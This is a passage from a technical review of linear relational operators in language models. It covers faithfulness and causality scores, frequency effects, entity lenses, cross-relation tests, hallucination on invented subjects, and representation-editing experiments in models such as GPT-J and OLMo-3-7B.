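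Constellations are therefore a better example for the 2023 argument than chief executives. OLMo-7B names the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average, and the causality score is 44%. GPT-J gets 276 of the 362 stars right, and its operator agrees with it on 41%. There are only 31 possible answers, too few to explain the low scores. One possible explanation is that many star names in the dataset indicate the constellation, such as "rho01 Cnc", where "Cnc" is the standard abbreviation for Cancer. A model could work out the constellation from those letters without knowing anything about the star, and that may be a different computation from recalling a fact. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model does it.

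Their evidence is correlational, as they acknowledge, because testing for causation would require retraining models on altered data. The link is also weaker for individual facts than for relations. From the operators' scores, they predicted an object's frequency to within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but their predictions of how often a subject and its object occur together were little better than guessing the average.

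Rohweder and colleagues found weaker correlations when they counted documents in the training data of OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with how often the subject and object appear in the same document, 0.57 with the frequency of the object, and 0.14 with the frequency of the subject, which could easily be chance. The model, relations, counting method and score all differ, so this is not a failed replication, but it is a reason not to quote the 0.82 as a result about faithfulness. Faithfulness and causality can differ widely, as they do for chief executives in GPT-J, where faithfulness is 6% and causality is 31%.

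An explanation based on frequency is also compatible with non-linear computation, since a model might retrieve its rarest facts non-linearly and its common ones almost linearly. The frequency results cast doubt on the idea that the relation determines which method the model uses.

### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues attribute low scores to the subject's representation. They argue that an operator works when the answer is already prominent among the model's likely outputs about the subject, before any prompt has named a relation.

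To measure this, they adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to find what a model is poised to put into words. The lens averages the model's Jacobians over many varied prompts and many output positions, multiplies a hidden state by that average, and decodes the result. It resembles an LRE without the constant term, and it isn't specific to one relation.

The entity lens is narrower. For companies, say, the researchers put other companies into the neutral prompt "… is known for" and compute the Jacobian at each one. With *J*ᵢ for the Jacobian and *s*ᵢ for the state of reference company *i*, they use two versions:

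non-contrastive lens = mean of *J*ᵢ*s*

contrastive lens = mean of *J*ᵢ(*s* − *s*ᵢ)

The contrastive version keeps only what distinguishes the company from the reference companies, so it is sensitive to the choice of references. In a test with 61 French speakers, the word "French" had a median rank of 47 when the reference people were not French speakers, and 665 when they all were. With the non-contrastive version, the median rank hardly changed.

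The researchers decode the lens and look up the rank of the token that the full model outputs when given the relation's prompt. A relation's score comes from the median rank over its subjects. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank is about 3 for the country of a city, 7 for a capital, 5,000 for a father and 32,000 for a chief executive. Across the 28 relations, the contrastive score has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, although the lens uses no relation prompts or objects. The correlation stays between 0.70 and 0.80 when any one type of subject is left out.

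The lens and the operator both rely on averaged Jacobians, so they might fail together for technical reasons. The same paper includes a check that uses no derivatives. The model writes 90 tokens after "… is best known for" and after a similar opening, and the check records how often the correct object appears. Over the 14 relations reported, this rate has a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens puts the object in its top five. The paper doesn't compare the rate with faithfulness, but its published figures give a rank correlation of about 0.70. That is close to the lens's own correlation with faithfulness, so their shared use of averaged Jacobians probably isn't the main reason for the lens's correlation.

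The results are less uniform in other models. The table gives the correlation with faithfulness for both versions of the lens and for the logit lens, which simply applies the decoder head to the unchanged subject state:

| Model | Contrastive lens | Non-contrastive lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
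| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The logit lens does better than the more complex entity lens in Qwen3 8B, slightly better in GPT-J, and about equally well in Mistral. GPT-J, the model used in the 2023 argument, has the weakest correlation of the seven models.

The correlation also depends heavily on the choice of neutral prompt. In Qwen3 8B, it was 0.34 with the original wording and ranged from 0.24 to 0.73 with other wordings. The researchers had a technical reason for adding a line break before the prompt, because they had noticed that the first position in the text produced unusually large hidden states, but they made the change after seeing a disappointing result. They used this version for four of the seven models.

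The lens scores explain only part of the failure on chief executives. The score is almost the same for chief executives (−4.50 on the paper's logarithmic scale) as for currencies (−4.49), yet the operators reach 5% on chief executives and 40% on currencies. If an answer isn't prominent in the subject state, the model must get it another way. It may look up the executive in later layers, using the company and the relation together, which would be the kind of non-linear step that Hernandez and colleagues proposed.

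The lens is also much better at ranking relations than at ranking the facts within them. Within each relation, Rohweder and colleagues compared each answer's rank under the lens with its rank under the operator. The median correlation was 0.235, and the values ranged from −0.40 for universities to 0.66. If only prominence mattered, the same facts should rank well on both measures.

### Names that lead to the wrong entity

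Part of this mismatch comes from names that the model connects with someone or something else. The dataset lists Rolf Thommessen as an actor, but the top token from the lens is "whistlebl". Rohweder and colleagues trace this to Advokatfirmaet Thommessen, a law firm known for digital whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, the top five tokens include "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the lens produces "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also refers to computer-controlled machine tools. The last few tokens of a name generally seem to determine which entity the model represents.

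This kind of confusion complicates any claim about facts, since failing to find "actor" in the state for Thommessen may have nothing to do with how the model gets from people to occupations. It explains low faithfulness less well, because an operator that reads the law firm from the subject state can still match the output of a model that makes the same mistake. The 2023 filter also removes most subjects that the model misidentifies, because the model would usually get facts about them wrong.

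Ambiguous names could still lower the score if the relation determines which entity is meant. Suppose a company shares its name with a fruit, and the name's state contains information about both. The words "chief executive" rule out the fruit, so the full model can answer correctly, but an operator applied to that state may not.

### Ten capitals that the operator misses

Capitals are one of the standard successes, yet in the test with 22 countries the operator missed ten capitals that OLMo-3-7B names correctly.

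For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, the operator repeated the country's name instead of giving the capital. For other countries it got wrong, it produced a famous city with some connection to the country, such as Paris for Ivory Coast, or a meaningless fragment. A repeated name suggests that the country is still the most prominent thing in the operator's output, and that the part of the subject state that carries the capital was too weak to displace it. When the researchers rebuilt the anchor from other countries 500 times, the number of correct capitals stayed between 10 and 14, so an unlucky anchor doesn't explain the errors.

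Most of the misses were among the less familiar countries that Rohweder and colleagues added to the dataset. If the original dataset had contained only countries like these, researchers might well have concluded in 2023 that the model computes the capital relation non-linearly.

The results for currencies are even more erratic. The operator had reached 40% with a tuned layer and β. On ten countries, it recovered one currency with β fixed at 3 and none with β at 5 or 10.

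### A test that would separate the explanations

A low score shows that one particular affine map, taken at one layer, can't replace the model's later layers for the subjects tested. When the map comes from the model's derivatives, the score also shows that these derivatives vary too much between subjects for their average to give the right answer. Neither result shows whether a better affine map exists or whether the subject state encodes the object.

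Training an affine map and a small non-linear network on the same subject states, then testing both on new subjects, could settle much of this. The target should be the model's own output, and the scoring should use complete names or objects with unique first tokens. If the affine map succeeds, the low score came from using the averaged Jacobian. If only the non-linear network succeeds, the state contains the object, but not in a form that an affine map can easily read. If both fail, the model may retrieve the answer after that layer, or there may be too few examples to learn from.

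Copying one company's whole subject state into a prompt about another company would help decide between those last two possibilities, because it requires no training. If the model then names the first company's chief executive, the state contains enough information to determine the answer.

Fathers are a better relation to start with than chief executives, because they provide more facts and their operator does almost as badly in GPT-J. Even LLaMA-13B completes only about 155 facts about chief executives, while it completes about 676 about fathers, judged by first token.

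A separate control for frequency would match the subjects of the two relations. A researcher could select companies that appear with their chief executives as often as the selected countries appear with their capitals in the training data, then compare the operators on only those subjects. If the gap between the two relations disappeared, rarity would explain it. If the gap remained, it would be much better evidence than the 2023 scores are that the model treats the two relations differently.

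## Whether the operator is specific to its relation

If an operator extracted from prompts about cities gives the right country for nearly every city, it may have captured the relation between a city and its country. Or it may have captured something broader, such as "the country connected with this thing", which would work equally well for dishes and monuments. It could also be passing on any information associated with the subject, while the constant term shifts the output towards countries. The score on cities would be the same in each case, so researchers distinguish between them by applying the operator to subjects from other relations, or by replacing one of its parts with a part of another operator.

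### Cross-evaluation

Christ and colleagues apply every operator in a collection to the subjects of every relation in it. They record the results in a square matrix *F*, where

*F*ⱼₗ = score of the operator for relation *j* on the subjects of relation *l*

The diagonal holds the ordinary scores, with each operator applied to its own relation. An off-diagonal entry shows, for example, how often the operator for dishes and their countries gives the right country for a landmark. With 47 relations, there are 2,209 entries, all scored by gold accuracy.

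Most operators work best on their own relation, but many off-diagonal entries are above zero, and several exceed 0.7. The operators that assign a gender to personal characteristics, university degrees and occupations also work on one another's subjects. Some overlaps have little to do with meaning. For example, the operator for the first letter of a word does well on superlatives, and Christ and colleagues suspect this is because many superlatives begin with the same token as the adjective.

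The pattern is clearer in the extended set of 79 relations, which includes many deliberate overlaps. High scores form blocks. One block contains relations whose objects are countries, another contains antonyms of both adjectives and nouns, and a third contains relations that need only copying, such as chips and their manufacturers. Scores are zero between blocks that share no property. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B show the same structure.

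Christ and colleagues conclude from this that the operators are "property extractors". In the body of the paper, they present this as a hypothesis about what operators predominantly capture. In the abstract, as published at NeurIPS 2025, they claim more broadly that the maps "do not encode distinct relations".

### How far the blocks support the property reading

Some of the high scores may depend little on any property of the subject. In the extended set, the three gender operators score around 0.65 in every combination. Because there are only two possible answers, this closes at most 30% of the gap between always giving the more common answer and a perfect score. The operator for occupations scores higher than the operator for characteristics on the 30 subjects of the characteristics relation. Both operators could be extracting gender, but they could also be biased toward the same one of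 the two words.

The operators for the inside and outside colours of fruit raise a similar problem. Each scores only about 0.3 on its own relation and about the same on the other's, although the two colours can differ, as in a kiwi, which is green inside and brown outside. Either the operators barely distinguish inside from outside, or both mostly produce a few common colours.

Scores of zero can also mislead. An operator that outputs "man" or "woman" can't name a country, so it would score zero on landmarks however broadly or narrowly it extracts gender. This affects the matrix for the original 47 relations, which Christ and colleagues describe as close to diagonal. The matrix is evidence against the broadest version of their claim, because if operators extracted only a few coarse properties, many more of them should be interchangeable. But most pairs of those relations have no answers in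 common, so their scores were certain to be low. Only pairs with overlapping answers can test whether an operator is specific to its relation.

Even where answers overlap, the blocks don't always match the expected properties. Christ and colleagues expected the gender relations to form one group, but they split into one group for roles, such as occupations and degrees, and another for the names of actors, athletes and other people. An operator for gender in general should have worked on both. The relations about age formed no group, which is less surprising because their answers include "lamb", "young" and years of birth.

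A relation can also be too broad for one operator. Lu and colleagues split the product-company relation into cars and software and fitted a separate map to each. The cosine gain rose by 0.018 for cars and 0.009 for software. These small improvements suggest that an operator may be better suited to a narrower relation than the one the dataset defines.

Christ and colleagues introduced the property reading to explain why collections of operators compress so well. Stored separately, the 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers. Their shared network reduces the subject state, the relation's vector and the output to a few dimensions each, and connects them through a small three-way table. One version they tried, with 100 dimensions for subjects, 100 for outputs and 8 for relations, takes about 932,000 numbers. However, the network compresses the original 47 relations well even though the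 matrix for those relations is nearly diagonal, so overlapping meanings can't be the whole explanation, as the paper acknowledges. That dataset also has only about 11,000 subject–object pairs, so even the small network has about 84 parameters for each pair it has to reproduce.

### Arithmetic relations

Arithmetic provides better evidence that operators can be specific. Christ and colleagues built 50 relations, such as "plus 6" and "minus 3", that apply to mostly the same numbers but give different answers. For example, "plus 6" maps 13 to 19, while "minus 3" maps it to 10. An operator that extracted only a broad property of 13 would fail on nearly all of these relations.

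They trained the shared network on three quarters of the relations and had it generate operators for the rest from the relations' vectors alone. These operators averaged 0.96 on the held-out relations over three runs. For ordinary relations, however, the generated operators had needed a closely related relation in the training set.

The property reading therefore can't hold for linear operators in general. Christ and colleagues suggest that ordinary relations may be too diverse, and their sample too sparse, for the network to interpolate between them as it does between "plus 5" and "plus 7". The arithmetic result shows that affine maps between number states can be relation-specific. It doesn't show that GPT-J adds numbers this way, because the network learned from correct answers.

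### Swapping the subject term

Cross-evaluation usually changes the subjects along with the relation. A landmark is in only one country, so an operator for "country of" and an operator for "country where this landmark stands" should give the same answer. A stricter test uses two relations with the same subjects but different answers.

Rohweder and colleagues ran such a test on capitals and largest cities in OLMo-3-7B. Australia is a suitable subject because its capital is Canberra and its largest city is Sydney, but France isn't, because Paris is both. Only nine of the 18 countries that the two relations share in the original dataset have different answers, so a perfect operator for capitals would score 50% on their largest cities. The researchers therefore extended the set to 22 countries.

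They then used the split of the operator into a subject term and an anchor. The ordinary operator for capitals is

β*W*(capital)*s* + *b*(capital)

and the recombined operator is

β*W*(largest city)*s* + *b*(capital)

Only the matrix comes from the other relation. The subject state, layer, β and anchor stay the same. For Australia, the recombined operator should give Sydney if the matrix determines which city the operator outputs, and Canberra if the anchor does.

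Several controls accompany the swap. One replaces the subject term with the entity lens, which comes from the neutral prompt "… is known for", and another takes the matrix from a prompt about currencies. The remaining two use the anchor alone, or the anchor with the lens for a different subject. The researchers repeated the experiment with athletes, using their sports and positions. The table shows how many answers matched the relation that supplied the anchor:

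| Anchor | Subjects | Own subject term | Other relation's term | Entity lens | Currency term | Anchor alone | Another subject's lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | – | 7 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | – | 6 | 3 |

The capital operator gives 12 capitals with its own subject term and 12 with the subject term for largest cities, and 11 are the same in both cases. When the largest-city operator uses the subject term for capitals, the number of largest cities it gives falls from 12 to 8. The anchor alone gives none of these cities, and neither does another subject's lens, which shows that the added term has to belong to the right country.

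A constant can distinguish between two cities in the same country because of how scores add up. Apart from normalisation, the decoder head's score for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their scores. Suppose the vectors give these scores for Australia:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Ottawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject term | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Capital anchor | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The subject term favours Australian cities, with Sydney slightly ahead, and the anchor favours capitals without distinguishing Canberra from Ottawa. Only their sum puts Canberra first. An anchor that favoured large cities would put Sydney first with the same subject term.

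### How much weight the swap can bear

The samples are small. In the reverse swap, four countries changed from right to wrong and none changed from wrong to right. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight, so the apparent difference between the two swaps could be due to chance.

The exact tie for capitals also depends on the anchor. Over Rohweder and colleagues' 500 rebuilt anchors, the average after the swap fell from 10.7 to 9.7 for capitals and from 11.3 to 9.3 for largest cities. Averaging over many anchors makes it less likely that an unusual one produced the result, but the test still covers the same countries.

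β also matters here, because a larger β gives the foreign matrix more weight and might let it override the anchor. The researchers chose a β of 3 after looking at an earlier version of the analysis, which used the same 24 athletes and 12 countries, seven of which are among the final 22. They published swap results only for this value.

Athletes are a weaker test than countries because an athlete's position also reveals the sport. A linebacker, for example, plays American football. The father and mother relations would be a better test than either, since they share 748 subjects and both have people's names as answers, but their operators agree with the model so rarely that there is almost no agreement for a swap to preserve.

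### Where the relation is stored

For capitals and largest cities, much of the difference between the two relations seems to be in the anchor. The matrix mainly supplies information about the country, including more than one of its cities. In Paccanaro and Hinton's original method, by contrast, the matrix alone represented the relation.

However, the matrix isn't entirely general. Replacing the subject term with one from the currency prompt reduces the number of capitals from 12 to 6, and the entity lens does only slightly better. The matrices for capitals and largest cities may therefore both favour information about cities. That would fit a moderate version of the property reading, in which the matrix extracts something like "cities of this country" and the anchor narrows it down to the capital or the largest city.

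In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found evidence of a similar division in another model, Pythia-2.8b. They calculated how much each attention head directly raises the score of each possible answer. Some heads read mainly from the subject and promote its attributes whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still promotes "basketball". Other heads read mainly from the words for the relation and promote many countries or many cities, almost regardless of the subject. The correct answer gets the highest score because both kinds of head promote it.

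These relation heads resemble the anchor, and the subject heads resemble the subject term. The match is imperfect because Chughtai and colleagues also found mixed heads that read from both the subject and the relation. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

The toy model in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* separates the two roles in another way. Each subject's vector is the sum of its attributes, and an MLP selects the one that matches the relation. When the researchers gave the model too few dimensions for 16 relations, 78% to 84% of its errors were true attributes of the right subject under the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. In those errors, the model had kept the subject's facts but selected the wrong one.

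If OLMo-3-7B selected facts in this way, the matrix should encode the choice of relation. Once the relation is fixed, picking out one part of a vector is a linear operation, so for Australia the largest-city matrix would keep Sydney and suppress Canberra. The 12 capitals in the swap are hard to reconcile with complete selection. Partial selection is still possible, and would help explain why the currency matrix does worse.

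The result for capitals may not extend to every relation. Xia and Kalita's operators for morphology worked almost as well without the constant, so the matrix must contain most of what distinguishes a plural from, say, a past tense. Repeating the swap on two morphological relations that both take verbs as subjects would show whether the operator computes the relation its matrix came from.

### Subjects that don't exist

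Invented subjects are the hardest case for an operator, because the model has no facts about them. If a model is asked which country the invented Tedoso Hall is in and names one, its answer must be based on the question, hints in the name, or what such buildings have in common. A good model should reply "I don't know." Lu and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models such questions, using 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations. They counted all specific answers as hallucinations, even hedged ones.

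They compared the hallucination rate for each relation with its cosine gain, which they had measured on real facts. Relations with a larger gain produced more invented answers in all four models. The researchers also repeated the comparison with a translation, which is a constant shift with no matrix:

| Model | Mean hallucination rate | Correlation with gain, affine map | Correlation with gain, constant shift |
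|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 63.5% | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.0% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.1% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

They propose that a linear relation lets the model easily produce a plausible object for any subject, including one it has never encountered. When a relation lacks this structure, producing an object is harder, and the model is more likely to refuse. An anchor that favours countries would make it easy to produce a country for Tedoso Hall. An anchor for fathers might favour names in general without making any one name likely.

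Errors about real subjects also fit this explanation. When the models gave a wrong answer about a real person, company or landmark, the answer was more often of the right type for relations with a larger cosine gain (correlations of 0.75 to 0.82). For example, one model attributed a camera accessory to Nike, which is a company, and another answer named a father for Yehudi Menuhin who doesn't appear to exist.

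The correlations are suggestive, but as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that linear structure causes hallucinations. They never applied the fitted maps to the invented subjects, so we don't know whether a map would produce the same country for Tedoso Hall as the model does. The comparison has only 15 points per model, one for each relation, and those relations differ in other ways. For instance, the models may have seen some of the questions far more often in training.

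The range of possible answers is a particular concern because, if most landmarks in a dataset are in a few countries, a map can easily fit the relation and a model can easily guess the answer, even if neither causes the other. Lu and colleagues tested six ways of controlling for the number and concentration of answers. The cosine gain still predicted hallucinations with five of them, but not clearly when they controlled for the effective number of answers (*p* = 0.09), which gives less weight to rare answers. A constant shift can bring vectors closer to the answers simply because the answers resemble one another, so the results for the shift add to this concern.

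Changing the wording of the instructions can also remove the effect. When the researchers told the models to answer only if they knew, two never hallucinated, Llama almost never did, and Mistral's rate fell to 3.9%. No significant correlation remained, although there were few hallucinations left to correlate. The relations and their linearity scores hadn't changed, so linear structure isn't enough to make a model answer. At most, it could make an answer available when the model is already likely to give one.

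A more direct test would extract an operator from real landmarks and apply it to Tedoso Hall. If it predicted the model's invented country better than a constant answer did, the researchers could remove that country's direction from the model's hidden state and see whether the model refused more often.

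## Testing the operator by intervening on the model

Suppose GPT-J stores each musician's instrument twice in the subject state, but uses only one copy to complete "plays the". A map that reads the other copy would produce the same output as the model for every musician, so comparing outputs wouldn't reveal the mistake. A researcher can test for it by overwriting the copy that the map reads. If the model still outputs the original instrument, the map is reading something that the model doesn't use.

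An operator made of derivatives is less vulnerable to this problem than a trained map, but derivatives describe only the response to very small changes. Hernandez and colleagues ran the operator backwards to test whether it also predicts the effect of a large change, such as the one that turns a trumpeter into a guitarist.

### Deriving the edit

Let *s* and *o* be the subject state and output state for Miles Davis, and *s*′ and *o*′ those for Cat Stevens, for whom GPT-J answers "guitar". If the operator holds for both musicians, then

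*o* = β*Ws* + *b*

*o*′ = β*Ws*′ + *b*

Subtracting the first line from the second removes *b*:

*o*′ − *o* = β*W*(*s*′ − *s*)

Solving for the difference between the two subject states gives the edit:

Δ*s* = (1/β) *W*⁻¹(*o*′ − *o*)

The researchers take *o* and *o*′ from two ordinary runs of the model and compute Δ*s*. They then run "Miles Davis plays the" again, add Δ*s* to the state at "Davis" after the chosen layer, and leave the remaining layers unchanged. The edit succeeds if the model's top token is now the first token of "guitar". The causality score is the share of edits that succeed.

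The operator's own output plays no part in this test. The operator supplies only the edit, and the model produces the answer.

After successful edits, GPT-J wrote fluent text that was often consistent with the new answer. For example, when an edit changed Apple to Google, the model wrote that Google had created Siri and then mentioned Google Maps. After an edit aimed at "walked", the model gave that word as the past tense of "close". This counts as a success by the definition, and it shows that the edit can override even a word visible in the prompt.

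### Why the full inverse fails

Any matrix can be broken down into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation. The stretch factors are called the matrix's singular values. Inverting the matrix means dividing by them, which amplifies small errors when some are close to zero.

Suppose *W* scales one direction by 10 and another by 0.01. The desired change in the output is 5 along the first and 0.1 along the second, but the 0.1 is only noise. Dividing by the singular values gives an edit of 0.5 in the first direction and 10 in the second. The edit is almost entirely noise, and it moves the state a long way in a direction that hardly affects *W*'s output.

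Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank inverse, which keeps the largest singular values and ignores the rest. In the example, it would leave an edit of 0.5 and 0. They chose a rank for each relation, from 17 for first names and gender to 243 for antonyms, out of a possible 4,096. The causality score rose with the rank up to about 256 and then declined, while faithfulness stayed stable. This is expected from the argument about noise, because applying *W* multiplies the noise by small numbers, while inverting it divides by them.

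### What the edits achieved

In GPT-J, the mean causality score was 0.81, against a mean faithfulness of 0.59. Causality was higher in 44 of the 46 relations:

| Relation | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Musician → instrument | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Country → currency | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| City → country | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Task → tool | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Person → father | 0.07 | 0.28 |
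| Company → chief executive | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Adjective → comparative | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Star → constellation | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Relations with high faithfulness tended to have high causality. The correlation was 0.84 when the researchers chose the layer and rank that gave the best causality, and 0.74 when they chose them for the best faithfulness. They also chose β to make the two measures agree as closely as possible, so the 0.84 is not independent confirmation of that agreement. At β = 1 the correlation was 0.58.

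Hernandez and colleagues compared the edits with an "oracle" that replaces *s*, the state for Miles Davis, with *s*′, the complete state for Cat Stevens. If the operator described the model's computation perfectly, *s* + Δ*s* would have the same effect as *s*′. For the relations they plotted layer by layer, the edit's success rate closely followed the oracle's, and both fell in the deeper layers.

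Two other controls write the answer into the subject's position. One inserts *o*′, the output state that produces "guitar", and the other inserts the decoder head's vector for that token. The edit behaved differently from both, so putting something related to "guitar" in that position doesn't by itself explain the edit's success. But these controls are easy to outperform, because neither vector is in the form that a middle layer normally receives. A closer control would compute the edit with another relation's matrix, or add a random vector of the same length. The random vector matters most for relations with two answers. For example, the score for whether an occupation suggests someone young or old is 1.00, but an edit that only suppressed "young" would probably produce "old".

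### Why edits succeed where prediction fails

The choice of layer probably explains part of the gap. Hernandez and colleagues measured faithfulness at the layer where edits worked best, which was layer 3 for currencies and layer 2 for cities and their countries. At such an early layer, the model may not yet have added the currency to the country's state, so an operator would have little information to use. An edit can still succeed there, because it may make Brazil's state resemble Japan's, and later layers then add the yen. The choice of layer doesn't explain the gap for chief executives, because the operator's faithfulness was low at every layer.

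Editing is also an easier task than prediction. The operator predicts a chief executive by picking out one name among hundreds using only the company's state. An edit starts from *o*′, which already encodes the desired name, so the operator only has to supply a direction that moves the output towards it. The constant *b* cancels out of the derivation, so any error in it lowers faithfulness but not causality. The later layers then run on the edited state, and their non-linear steps can complete the change to the output.

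The edits also differ in size from those in the derivation, where Δ*s* includes a factor of 1/β. Hernandez and colleagues left this factor out because they found that edits needed to be larger to work well. Their edits were therefore 2.25 times the length derived for their best GPT-J operator. As a result, the two mean scores, for faithfulness and causality, belong to operators with different slopes. The edits with a mean causality of 0.81 come from *W* with β = 1, where mean faithfulness is 0.43.

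The earlier tanh example shows why an oversized edit can score so well. The slope averaged over *x* = −1 and *x* = 1 was 0.42. Moving the output from −0.76 to 0.76 requires a step of 2, but the inverse gives a step of 1.52/0.42, or 3.6. The edit lands at 2.6, where tanh is 0.99. If the decoder head's prediction depends only on whether the output is positive, the edit still succeeds, and an operator with the wrong slope gets a perfect score.

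Something similar happens when researchers steer language models by adding a vector to a hidden state. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that behaviour follows an S-shaped curve as the vector gets longer, changing roughly in proportion at first and then levelling off. A score based on the top token can't distinguish an edit of the right size from a much larger one on the flat part of the curve. Plotting success against edit length would show whether the length given by *W* is special.

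Leakage, by contrast, makes edits fail. The deeper the edit, the more information about the original subject has already reached later positions, where the edit can't change it. Hernandez and colleagues suspect this is why causality drops at earlier layers than faithfulness does. The oracle's similar decline supports this explanation, since the oracle doesn't depend on the operator.

Leakage may also explain why edits do worse than predictions for constellations. If the tokenizer splits the abbreviation in a star's name, some of its letters lie at positions that the edit doesn't touch, and the model could get the old constellation from them. Leakage should also lower the oracle's score for stars, so that score would help to test this explanation.

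### Inverted operators as concept directions

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, use the inverse to find concepts. For a concept such as "located in France", they take the vectors that represent "France" as an answer, subtract the operator's constant, apply the low-rank inverse and average the results. They then scale the average to length one, which gives a direction in the space of subject states. The subject state for a city in France should have a large dot product with this direction.

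They changed the operator to predict the state at a layer well before the last (layer 21 in Llama-2-7B), averaged over all the answer's tokens so that "Bill Gates" and "Bill Clinton" no longer look the same. To deal with leakage, they edited the last subject token at every layer, subtracting the direction for the old answer and adding the direction for the new one.

The researchers compared their directions with those from a linear SVM and with simple averages of the subject states for each answer. Accuracy is the share of new subjects that a method assigns to the right object:

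| Method | Accuracy, Llama-2-7B | Causality, Llama-2-7B | Accuracy, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted operator | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SVM | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Averaged states | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.56 |

These causality scores aren't comparable with the 2023 scores. Chanin and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new object became more probable than the old one, even if a third token was more probable than both. They also left out relations such as capitals, in which each object belongs to a single subject, because there would be no new subjects to test.

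The SVM baseline uses no information about how the model responds to changes, yet its directions redirect GPT-J 76% of the time, compared with 84% for the operator. The operator's advantage is therefore about eight points, and any direction that separates the answers well may achieve most of a high causality score.

When the researchers built the operator from a single example, its accuracy was 0.69 if the example's object differed from the concept they were looking for, and 0.31 if it was the same. They suspect a regularising effect but say they don't yet understand the result.

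### Pathways that the model normally leaves unused

An edit can produce the right answer through a mechanism that the model doesn't use on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) raised this objection to a related technique, activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. The oracle is an example of activation patching, but the objection was to the version that copies only the component along a chosen direction.

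The paper illustrates the problem using a tiny network. It turns an input *x* into three hidden values, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs the third value plus twice the second, so the output always equals the input. The first value is disconnected because the output doesn't depend on it. The second is dormant because it could affect the output but is always zero, so the output comes entirely from the third.

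In the run with input 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Patching in the component from input 5 along the direction that mixes the first two values equally changes them to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for input 5, even though the patch doesn't change the third value, which normally carries the signal. The patch works because the disconnected first value differs between the inputs, and patching along the mixed direction turns part of that difference into a change in the normally dormant second value, which affects the output.

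Makelov and colleagues found this in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model has to name the person who receives an object. They trained two directions to carry the order in which two names appear, one inside an MLP layer and one in the hidden state between layers. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

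| Location | Trained direction | Same direction without its disconnected part | Entire activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside an MLP layer | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Hidden state between layers | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and replacing the entire MLP activation doesn't help at all. The researchers also found a more effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. They saw the same pattern for facts in GPT-2-XL, where they trained directions that made the model say the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

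Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these effects reflect representations that the network spreads over many units. They point out that a patch along the third hidden value, which carries the input to the output, also fails the test, because removing the disconnected part of its direction changes the result from 5 to 1.8. But this result depends on whether the remaining direction is rescaled. Rescaling it to length one restores the full 5, and does the same for the direction that Makelov and colleagues call illusory, so the toy network can't settle the dispute.

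Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments carry more weight. They argue that the MLP patch found nothing, because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that shifts the preference by half is significant. In the Eiffel Tower experiments, each direction was trained on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues argue that such training may only produce a direction that returns one answer, and that researchers should train on many facts and test on others.

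### What the dispute means for the operator

The operator meets the generalisation requirement because one matrix built from eight subjects has to produce the edits for all the others. It also avoids the half of the problem that involves disconnected directions. If a direction affects nothing downstream, the derivative along it is zero, so the low-rank inverse never produces an edit with a component in that direction.

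In the toy network, the operator from hidden values to output is (0, 2, 1), and its inverse gives (0, 1.6, 0.8) as the shortest change that raises the output from 1 to 5. The edited state, (1, 1.6, 1.8), does give 5, but 3.2 of the 4 added points come through the second hidden value, which is zero for every real input. The true state for input 5 is (5, 0, 5). The operator is perfectly faithful and its edits always work, but they act mostly through a value that the network never uses on real inputs. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that Δ*s* shows where the model stores the instrument.

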